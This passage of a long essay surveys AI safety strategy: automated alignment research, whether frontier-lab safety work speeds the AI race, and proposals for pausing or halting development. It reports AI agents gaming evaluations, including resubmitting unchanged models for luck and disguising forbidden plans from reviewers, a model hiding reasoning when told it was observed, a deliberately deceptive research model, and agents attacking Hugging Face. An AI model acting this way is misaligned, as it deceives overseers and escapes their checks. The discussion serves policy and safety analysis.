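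The agents mostly adapted known techniques. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing flattery were versions of one approach that builds on a 2023 paper. This work is useful, and a human team would need far longer to try so many versions, but it falls short of discovering why a superintelligence would be safe.

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the full plan, in which a model helped align a slightly stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution needed only about 2,400 training examples and reached 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, Sonnet was trying to raise the score on the same kind of audit, and the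 audit covered only the ten failures.

The agents sometimes cheated while researching how to reduce cheating, and monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the flagged attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method. But Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and much of the monitoring, so a blind spot in the model could affect both. According to the study, the agents also weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

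### The same model without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 a task with no score to improve. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how well people can control the personas that language models adopt, which is quite close to alignment. The other was how a model for tables of data can detect that new data differs from the data it was given earlier. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 to run the model, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

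They rejected both. The paper on personas got 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables got 1.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing all but one of the technical faults they met. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed in advance had wrongly expected them to get stuck at this stage, which is a reason not to assume their other weaknesses will last.

Their judgement was much worse. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, objected that an agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts too, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. They left more than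 half of their budget for running the model unused.

This study is small. Its graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same weaknesses. Copies of that model also took part in the Hugging Face attack, so a model could help break into a company before it could write an acceptable research paper. This slightly supports the commenter's point about Stalin, although breaking into a company is far easier than taking over the world.

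These failures still offer some encouragement for the plan. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, so AI might help with checking even where it can't yet do the research. But both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers recognise quality or reject everything. The experts also had the unusual advantage of having spent months on the same questions. Wentworth worries about a bad solution to a problem that no human has solved, where nobody has that experience.

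### Failures without a test

Chen and colleagues say the main gap in their approach is that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Without a benchmark, automated researchers have no score to improve.

Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment it encountered in 2026, according to its own assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Automated researchers can now work on the problem because people have seen it happen. This approach is reasonable for failures people survive, but if humanity gets only one try at superintelligence, it can't use the decisive failure to build a benchmark afterwards. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work,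 training a model to predict which new failures the next generation will have, using earlier generations as practice.

Even when researchers test for a known failure, a good score may not last. Christiano says that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The Petri audits and the unseen benchmark offer some protection against that, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

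Harder failures would also slow the research down. With 30-minute runs, one chip can try 48 methods a day. If a failure only appears after an agent has worked for three days, the same chip can try about ten a month. More chips would help, but capabilities researchers also want them and usually get quicker feedback. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up in step with AI's abilities. It responds to forecasts that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months.

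Lermen wants proponents to explain why they expect to have even that long. In the comments on his post, he accepts that some of his arguments don't address the best version of the plan, in which a company is really trying and has a lead over its rivals. But that version depends on the lead, and Christiano expects AI to start speeding up capabilities research within a year or two. Even Carlsmith told his commenters that restraint on capabilities is extremely important, whether or not automating alignment research succeeds.

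## Does safety work at the leading AI companies speed up the race?

Having AI systems do alignment research helps little if capabilities speed up just as much, and some critics say that safety work at the big companies has been speeding up capabilities for years. In their view, it makes products more useful, improves companies' reputations, and helps them recruit. They also say it led cautious people to start another frontier company and let voluntary promises take the place of laws. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

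### Learning from human feedback

The usual example of safety work speeding up the race is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's ratings. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 because he thought it would help with alignment, and he planned to build on it so that people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily judge. OpenAI also used it to make ChatGPT, which set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

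*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defended that research a few months after ChatGPT came out. Christiano argued that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can study the harder problems, that more ambitious ways of supervising AI use many of the same parts as RLHF, and that someone else would have developed RLHF eventually. He compared slowing AI by leaving it bad at doing what people want to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn voters against new ones. He also argued that slowing AI this way would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then rush to invest when they realized their mistake. He guessed, "wildly", that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

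In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the harm was much greater. He thought ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF and had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good the models had become, so training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. Their views turned out to be closer than they had first seemed. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka said eight to sixteen. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which implies that RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks by his estimate.

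He later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he called it economically unviable. If Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, then RLHF mattered a lot commercially, but that premise was an outsider's guess.

Even Habryka's figure is tiny next to the thirty years Yudkowsky thinks alignment needs. Habryka was more worried that ChatGPT had made regulation harder by drawing more companies into the race, an effect that an estimate in weeks doesn't capture. Christiano thought RLHF was a weaker argument against people like him than the fact that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models at all.

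### Safety tests that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a similar overlap in safety tests. They combined 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as maths and reasoning, into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best separated the models. They then checked whether the models ranked in the same order on each safety test as they did on capability. A correlation of 100% would mean an identical order, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

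| Safety benchmark | What a good score requires | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
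| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer the user favours | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several of the safety tests were therefore hard to distinguish from capability tests. A company could build a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

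But the correlations show only that more capable models do better on certain tests, as expected for GPQA, not that safety research made the models more capable. The sycophancy result even supports the safety teams, because it means flattery got worse as models improved and wouldn't have gone away without someone working on it.

These figures are from July 2024 and cover models such as Llama-3 70B, so they are now out of date. The study by Chen and colleagues is newer and uses a different kind of test. Its fixes for flattery and deception worked even though the models had not become more capable in general, so at least some safety scores can improve without a better model.

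For the newest models, a good safety score may partly reflect how well the model recognises tests, which is a capability too. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading.

### Reputation and recruits

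According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. OpenAI released it anyway and called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". If that account is right, the company got credit for testing its model without having to act on the testers' doubts.

Safety work also helps companies hire. Dario Amodei says many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become more interested in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the dynamic but suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job.

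Amodei tells the story to show how good practices spread. It also shows that a reputation for safety attracts talented people to a company building frontier models, and many of them don't end up working on safety. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he joined Anthropic in October 2024 largely because he believed in its altruism. He worked on training models to use computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He quit about two years later, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

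How much a safety-focused company's recruits speed up the race depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who would have trained models at Google adds little by training them at Anthropic, while someone who would have stayed out of AI adds a lot. Nobody seems to have counted how many of each there are.

A safety team can also lose its members' trust. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). His job drew attention to his departure, so a safety team can damage a company's reputation as well as improve it.

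### A careful company joins the race

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to put safety first. Zarkesh says the company was unsure at first whether to do capabilities research at all, and then planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it. He says it eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as desirable. He thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and giving Chinese developers better models to train theirs on.

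He doesn't quantify any of this. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to an Associated Press story on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That estimate makes it hard to describe Anthropic as merely keeping up, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic's progress sped up the other companies.

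Jacob Coxon resigned in September mainly over this issue. He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* also quotes him calling this a "hubristic gamble" and saying that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

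Forlini (2026) complains in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave no documents and no examples of leaders ignoring a warning. That's a fair complaint about his charge that the companies act irresponsibly. His account of their motives has better support, because Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, agreed with it. Marks wrote that developers continue because of "commercial incentives and a belief that they are in a race" with less responsible companies (TheWrap, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, 2026). Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares shortly before the company went public, so he had no obvious financial reason to give this account.

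Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because the better it thinks of them, the harder it becomes to justify its own speed on safety grounds. He points out that OpenAI recently published how well its underlying models predict text, information that labs normally guard closely, with no assurance that anyone would do the same. He calls this a "true olive branch", though he admits that OpenAI may expect a slowdown based on that measure to work in its own favour.

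### The case for staying at the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the odds that building AI leads to disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In his view, if several companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, it matters a great deal that a careful one is among the leaders. He wants a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a safer practice is workable and competition for staff and customers pushes the others to copy it.

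A leading AI company can also study dangers that don't exist in weaker models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Hubinger's 2023 work on a version of Claude that would deliberately deceive its users, which he wanted to use to see which training methods removed the deception. He needed a capable model for this, but not necessarily the best in the world.

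There is also some evidence that a leading company can influence its rivals. When Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz says both companies have since given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Still, it seems unlikely that OpenAI would have made the promise at the request of a small nonprofit.

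Anthropic says it has also made sacrifices. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's claims that the company held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Amodei was answering the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose complaints, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, include deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research.

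Calvin's list also includes a September 29 remark by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, that "you can't do safety from second place". As a general claim, this is clearly false. Safety teams at other companies do useful work, and Mowshowitz points out that the race to the top also works from second place, since a recruit can praise the practices of the second-best company.

A better argument for being first is that only the leader can halt the frontier by stopping, at least until another company catches up. That only helps if the leader is willing to use up its lead, and Zarkesh was disturbed by how reluctant Anthropic seemed to make any decision that risked falling behind.

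### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. It committed the company to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. It relies on published goals, which Anthropic grades itself on, and on arguments that a model is safe. Anthropic concedes in it that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

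Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promising to stop alone no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, accepts his logic and says it should worry people. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, although the post doesn't claim that one caused the other.

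People had relied on the promise. Someone at Anthropic who pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including when rivals weren't making similar commitments, but admitted that people could easily think it had firmly committed to pause even if its rivals didn't, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post said that Anthropic employees had never told them the commitment depended on what other companies did. OpenAI had already added a clause in 2025 saying that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

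This is fairly strong evidence that company policies can't replace laws, because the promise failed under the competition it was supposed to withstand. It is much weaker evidence that the policies prevented laws, since Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, and Amodei now wants mandatory testing by government agencies or independent groups, with regulators able to block unsafe models. He writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

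On the other hand, a bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with a few congressional offices would have overridden parts of state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that any such override should be narrow and that Anthropic would revise the text. Mowshowitz prints Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, and thinks it was a bad sign that the company offered such terms at all. So Anthropic has influence in Washington, but people who want strict rules can't assume it will always use that influence to support such rules.

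### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026, which counts against the claim that competition makes this impossible. After finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer to tighten security and run more tests. Anthropic reported in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had also paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

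On November 30 Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others. Amodei called the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

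The delay is small compared with how fast Anthropic is moving. Even if it had stopped all of the company's progress for six weeks, another six weeks at twice the speed of a year earlier would have taken the company as far as twelve weeks at the old speed. The delay stopped much less than that, since it applied to only one stage of training for one model.

Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic for the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because the company disclosed one of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk.

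Anthropic added another rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Alignment and security researchers can use it immediately. The company decides which research falls into which category, and this can be hard. People still disagreed about how to classify RLHF years after the work was done.

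Rodriguez thinks a company that pauses alone will lose more ground in the future than it would now. Today, a company that stops for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's AI systems could do all of its research, the rival might make several months of progress in that time. If she's right, companies gave up little in the pauses of 2026 compared with what they would have to give up later, so those pauses are little reason to expect a long voluntary stop when stopping matters most.

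### What would have happened without them?

Christiano thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without him. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would help OpenAI sell products. So even if removing one researcher from history might change very little, removing everyone who entered AI because they worried about safety could change a lot. That group would include Yudkowsky, who helped DeepMind's founders find their first major backer.

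The same difficulty applies to Anthropic. Without it, OpenAI and Google would have one fewer strong competitor. But its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and built better models there, and other investors might have funded a different rival with no interest in safety. Zarkesh finds the company's overall effect hard to justify. Marks hopes his safety research there will make extinction less likely, and Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best. All three have seen the company from the inside, and each has an obvious reason to want to have made the right choice.

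If the companies had grown just as large without their safety teams, the race would probably be about as fast, because the money would still be there. But the public would know less about the race. Coxon's warning carried more weight because two of Anthropic's safety leads confirmed it within hours, and a company without safety researchers would have had nobody in that role to confirm it.

The evidence doesn't support a numerical estimate, but the extra competitor seems to speed up the race much more than any safety technique does.

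Most of the harm critics describe comes from tying safety work to a company that trains frontier models. Groups such as METR and Redwood Research don't train frontier models, so this criticism applies much less to them.

The companies' defence also depends on the assumption that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't. An enforced halt that covered every developer would make that assumption false. Amodei says that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included those states.

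## Why a halt without an end date instead of a temporary pause?

Amodei rejects a halt, and the slowdown he proposed in September is much milder. Progress would "still seem fast", he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and nobody would have to stop training. His plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, would first put outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then set common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress among companies in democracies, and finally try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment.

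Dario Amodei had thought the 2023 open letter premature. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he says the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind because AI systems had begun helping to build their successors, and because of the attack on Hugging Face.

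Amodei had already signed a more cautious statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. In it, employees of the leading AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI, in case the world needs them. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives also signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz cites a rough count that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed.

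Two other groups have written much longer plans. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, from 2024, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for about twenty years. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, is a detailed story in which America and China agree to slow down together, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The story is offered as a recommendation, not a prediction.

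| Proposal | Length | Trigger | Scope | Who decides on restart | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 open letter | At least six months | None; starts at once | All laboratories; training beyond GPT-4 | Not stated | Voluntary, with a government moratorium if laboratories refuse |
| Company "if-then" commitments | Until safeguards are ready | A model reaches a set level of capability | One company | That company | The company's own |
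| *A Narrow Path* | About 20 years | None; starts at once | Worldwide; superintelligence and the AI that could lead to it | International institutions | National laws, then a treaty |
| Plan A | About ten years, including complete stops | A US–China deal, in 2029 in the story | Worldwide; a capability ceiling that rises over time | The US and China together | Inspections and the threat of destroying a cheat's chips |
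| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not stated | Not stated | Frontier development, internationally | Not stated | Asks governments to develop the tools |
| Amodei's essay | Hopes to gain a year or two | None; starts now | Companies in democracies first | No restart, because training never stops | Outside evaluators, then government rules |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No end date; possibly decades | None; starts when the treaty does | Worldwide; large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A council that the US and China lead | Sanctions, and disruption of projects if those fail |

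Who decides when training restarts may matter more than how long the halt is planned to last, because that determines what happens if people disagree. After a six-month pause, training resumes unless everyone agrees to an extension, whereas the ban in MIRI's treaty stays in place unless the governments in charge agree to lift it.

### Why not set a date?

MIRI's treaty has no end date because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race. But it might not be enough, and they would rather have a treaty that governments can end early than one that expires too soon. They add that even if alignment turned out to be easy, the world would need years to deal with other problems, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

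A temporary pause can end before alignment is solved. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter could have ended in September 2023, and three years later Hubinger wrote that there was still no plan for aligning superintelligence.

However, if nobody can say how long alignment will take, nobody can promise governments that an undated halt will end, and they would be giving up the benefits of better AI for an unknown length of time. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander writes that preventing technological progress is "historically one of the worst possible bets". An undated halt could also outlast its purpose, because officials might get everyone killed by lifting it too early but would face only complaints for lifting it too late. MIRI proposes tying the restart to conditions instead of a date, which helps only if people can agree on when those conditions are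 met.

### Why not wait for a warning?

Under an if-then commitment such as Anthropic's scaling policy, a company takes extra precautions only when a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. This approach is appealing because nobody has to give up anything until there is a specific danger.

Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop a dangerous ability. A company that tests a model after training it may find that the model is already dangerous. Governments would then have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is much more intrusive. A model that could do AI research would be even worse, because it could find more efficient methods and make a limit on chips less effective.

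Waiting also makes a later halt harder to verify, because companies keep selling chips to more places and inspectors would have to find them all. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably didn't exist in 2025, but they expect governments to become more interested in building them as they realize what superintelligence could do.

Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier but suggested that companies would probably continue their research and could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, which is a good reason to doubt that withholding capabilities from the public would be enough. In response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Alex Amadori of ControlAI argued that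 the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not only its deployment.

The employees' letter offers a compromise, which is to build the tools for a halt now and decide later whether to use them. But Alexander reports that the technology for monitoring data centres in Plan A would take one or two years to develop. Amodei warned in September that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents could be powerful enough to set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is far short of extinction, but if both estimates are right, the first serious emergency could come before the tools are ready. This is an argument for starting on them immediately, and it gives some support to people who would rather halt development until they are ready.

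### Why stop everywhere?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the stop elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A halt that lasts decades therefore has to cover every country.

The six-month figure comes from comparing how capable each country's models were in 2025, so it measures how far behind the followers were, not how quickly they would advance with nobody ahead of them. Zarkesh says that Chinese developers have trained their models on American ones, and a pause would leave them with no newer American models to learn from, so overtaking could take longer than catching up. But even if it took two or three times as long, a lone American pause would be far too short for the decades of research that Yudkowsky thinks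 alignment needs.

The estimate is a problem for Amodei too, because he hopes to gain a year or two and insists that China must not overtake America and its allies in that time. He therefore wants to lengthen their lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and by protecting American models from theft. These measures might work, but they make it harder to persuade China to agree to a treaty. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers". Yet Alberto also thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down.

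Companies have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in a game where each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone stopped. Altman said after the attack on Hugging Face that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and his company endorsed the employees' letter. But a company can endorse a request for tools without falling behind its competitors.

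### The overhang

A pause on training can end with a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because researchers keep finding better methods and factories keep making chips during the pause. Both pile up until companies can use them. People call this buildup an overhang, or sometimes "dry tinder".

Suppose that governments ban frontier training for three years but leave research alone. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the amount of compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls to a third each year. After one year, the same chips are worth three times as much, after two years nine times, and after three years:

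3 × 3 × 3 = 27

On the day the pause ended, a company with the same chips could therefore train a model that would have needed 27 times as many chips when the pause began. If its chip supply had also doubled every year, it would have eight times as many chips, and the total increase would be 216-fold (27 × 8).

After a temporary pause, companies might jump in one training run to the level AI would have reached by then without the pause. Without it, they would have reached that level through several generations of models, and researchers could have studied each generation and corrected some of its faults. Such a jump is especially bad if you think, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that the main danger is an AI that differs too much from the ones people have tested.

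A permanent compute cap doesn't solve the problem either, because training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after three years, achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP does today. To hold capabilities still, governments would have to lower the cap by two-thirds every year. After ten years, training a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than two. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues say may be impossible and would be wrong in any case.

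This is why MIRI's treaty also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable. If the ban worked perfectly, the multiplier would stay at one. If methods still improved by 20% a year, the value of the chips would be multiplied by only about 1.7 after three years, but by about 240 after thirty. So even a fairly effective research ban might not be enough for a halt of the length MIRI has in mind.

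These figures assume smooth progress, but progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold in one step, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. Another such discovery could undermine a compute cap with little warning. But a limit on training might slow research even without a ban on research, because researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* claims that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale, but gives no source. If that is even roughly right, the 27-fold example is too pessimistic.

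The treaty does much less about existing chips. It lets people keep using them to run today's models, as long as inspectors can see what they are doing. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke the agreement might therefore be able to move quickly, whereas rebuilding the chip industry from nothing could take a decade or more. They accept this risk so that people can keep the AI they already have. Someone who worked on Plan A suggests restricting chips instead of research. He thinks heavy limits on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if research continued.

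### Slowing down without stopping for good

Plan A is the most detailed alternative to an indefinite halt from people who take the danger about as seriously as MIRI does. In its scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the next president offers China a deal. The two countries track down about 98.5% of existing AI chips, take joint control of new ones, and move them all into data centres that both sides can inspect. Frontier development pauses for a couple of years, according to Semafor. Companies then resume training more capable models, under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios' *First look* (2026)).

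In the mid-2030s, they stop at AIs that are about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these AIs in guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and use AIs from other companies and countries to monitor them. Billions of copies work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very confident that this work has succeeded, they hand some government functions to aligned AIs, and superintelligence follows.

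*AI 2040* treats a full shutdown, which it calls "Plan S", sympathetically but argues that it would be unstable. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives two main objections: the agreement would "almost certainly fall apart within a few years (or decades)", and the longer it lasted, the more likely it would be that someone secretly built superintelligence. Alexander points out that the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran about two years after it took effect, and that the main American–Russian agreements on nuclear arms lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. He also says that a country that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to get a decisive advantage from them, which is reassuring if the plan lasts ten years but not if it lasts thirty.

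The longer a halt has to last, the more stable the agreement behind it must be. If an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. For an even chance of lasting thirty years, the annual risk would have to be about 2.3%. Nobody knows what the real risk would be, and an agreement might become more stable as countries got used to it. Still, people who think alignment needs thirty years of human work need a much more durable agreement than Plan A requires.

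Plan A's advantage depends on whether AI can do much of that work. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes Soares, who calls the plan "the best concrete vision of a positive future" he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. Soares expects people who work with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts that people who had got so close to building it would listen. He doesn't consider Plan A completely hopeless, because he can imagine it producing evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

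One co-author told a critic that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A", which suggests the team is less committed to its side of the argument than readers might expect.

The two plans also fail in different ways. If an agreement on a halt collapses after ten years, the race resumes with more chips and perhaps more secret projects, but also with ten more years of alignment research. If Plan A's governments raise the ceiling too high, they may lose control of AI even while the agreement is working as intended. I expect someone with MIRI's view of alignment to worry more about that mistake than about collapse, and someone who trusts the guarded data centres to worry more about collapse.

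### A shorter pause, or one that governments might accept

Another objection is that governments and companies will tolerate only so much delay, so any delay should be saved for when it is most useful. If laboratories had stopped for three years in spring 2023, the pause would have ended in spring 2026 with GPT-4 still the best model anyone could study. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. In his view, a year studying them is more useful than a year studying GPT-4, and a year studying even more capable models might be more useful still.

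This is a good argument against stopping too early, but it depends on someone recognising the right moment and being able to stop quickly. Developers who wait for the most informative model will also be close to building the most dangerous one. MIRI doesn't think anyone can judge how close, and the companies' record of noticing problems in 2026 gives little reason to think they can.

The political objection is that an open-ended demand might prevent a more modest one from succeeding. Mowshowitz thinks the employees' letter succeeded partly because it separated preparing to slow down from slowing down now, used the word "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and didn't spell out the full danger. This let people with very different views of AI sign it. It's hard to imagine 1,200 employees, or their companies, endorsing a ban that might last for decades.

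But milder proposals have also met resistance. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind supported Amodei's much milder proposal, but according to Alberto, President Trump still refused it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Semafor compared even Plan A to a fairy tale. If governments reject small requests as well as large ones, advocates of a halt lose less by asking for what they think is necessary.

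MIRI's treaty and Plan A also start with much the same steps. MIRI would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and both plans require governments to find the world's AI chips and inspect how people use them. A government could do all that without deciding whether to stop for two years or thirty. Under MIRI's approach, a government might refuse to count its chips because it thinks it would be agreeing to a decades-long halt. But if the long-term aim were hidden, leaders might set up only what a short pause requires and then find that they need a long one.

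## What would the treaty forbid?

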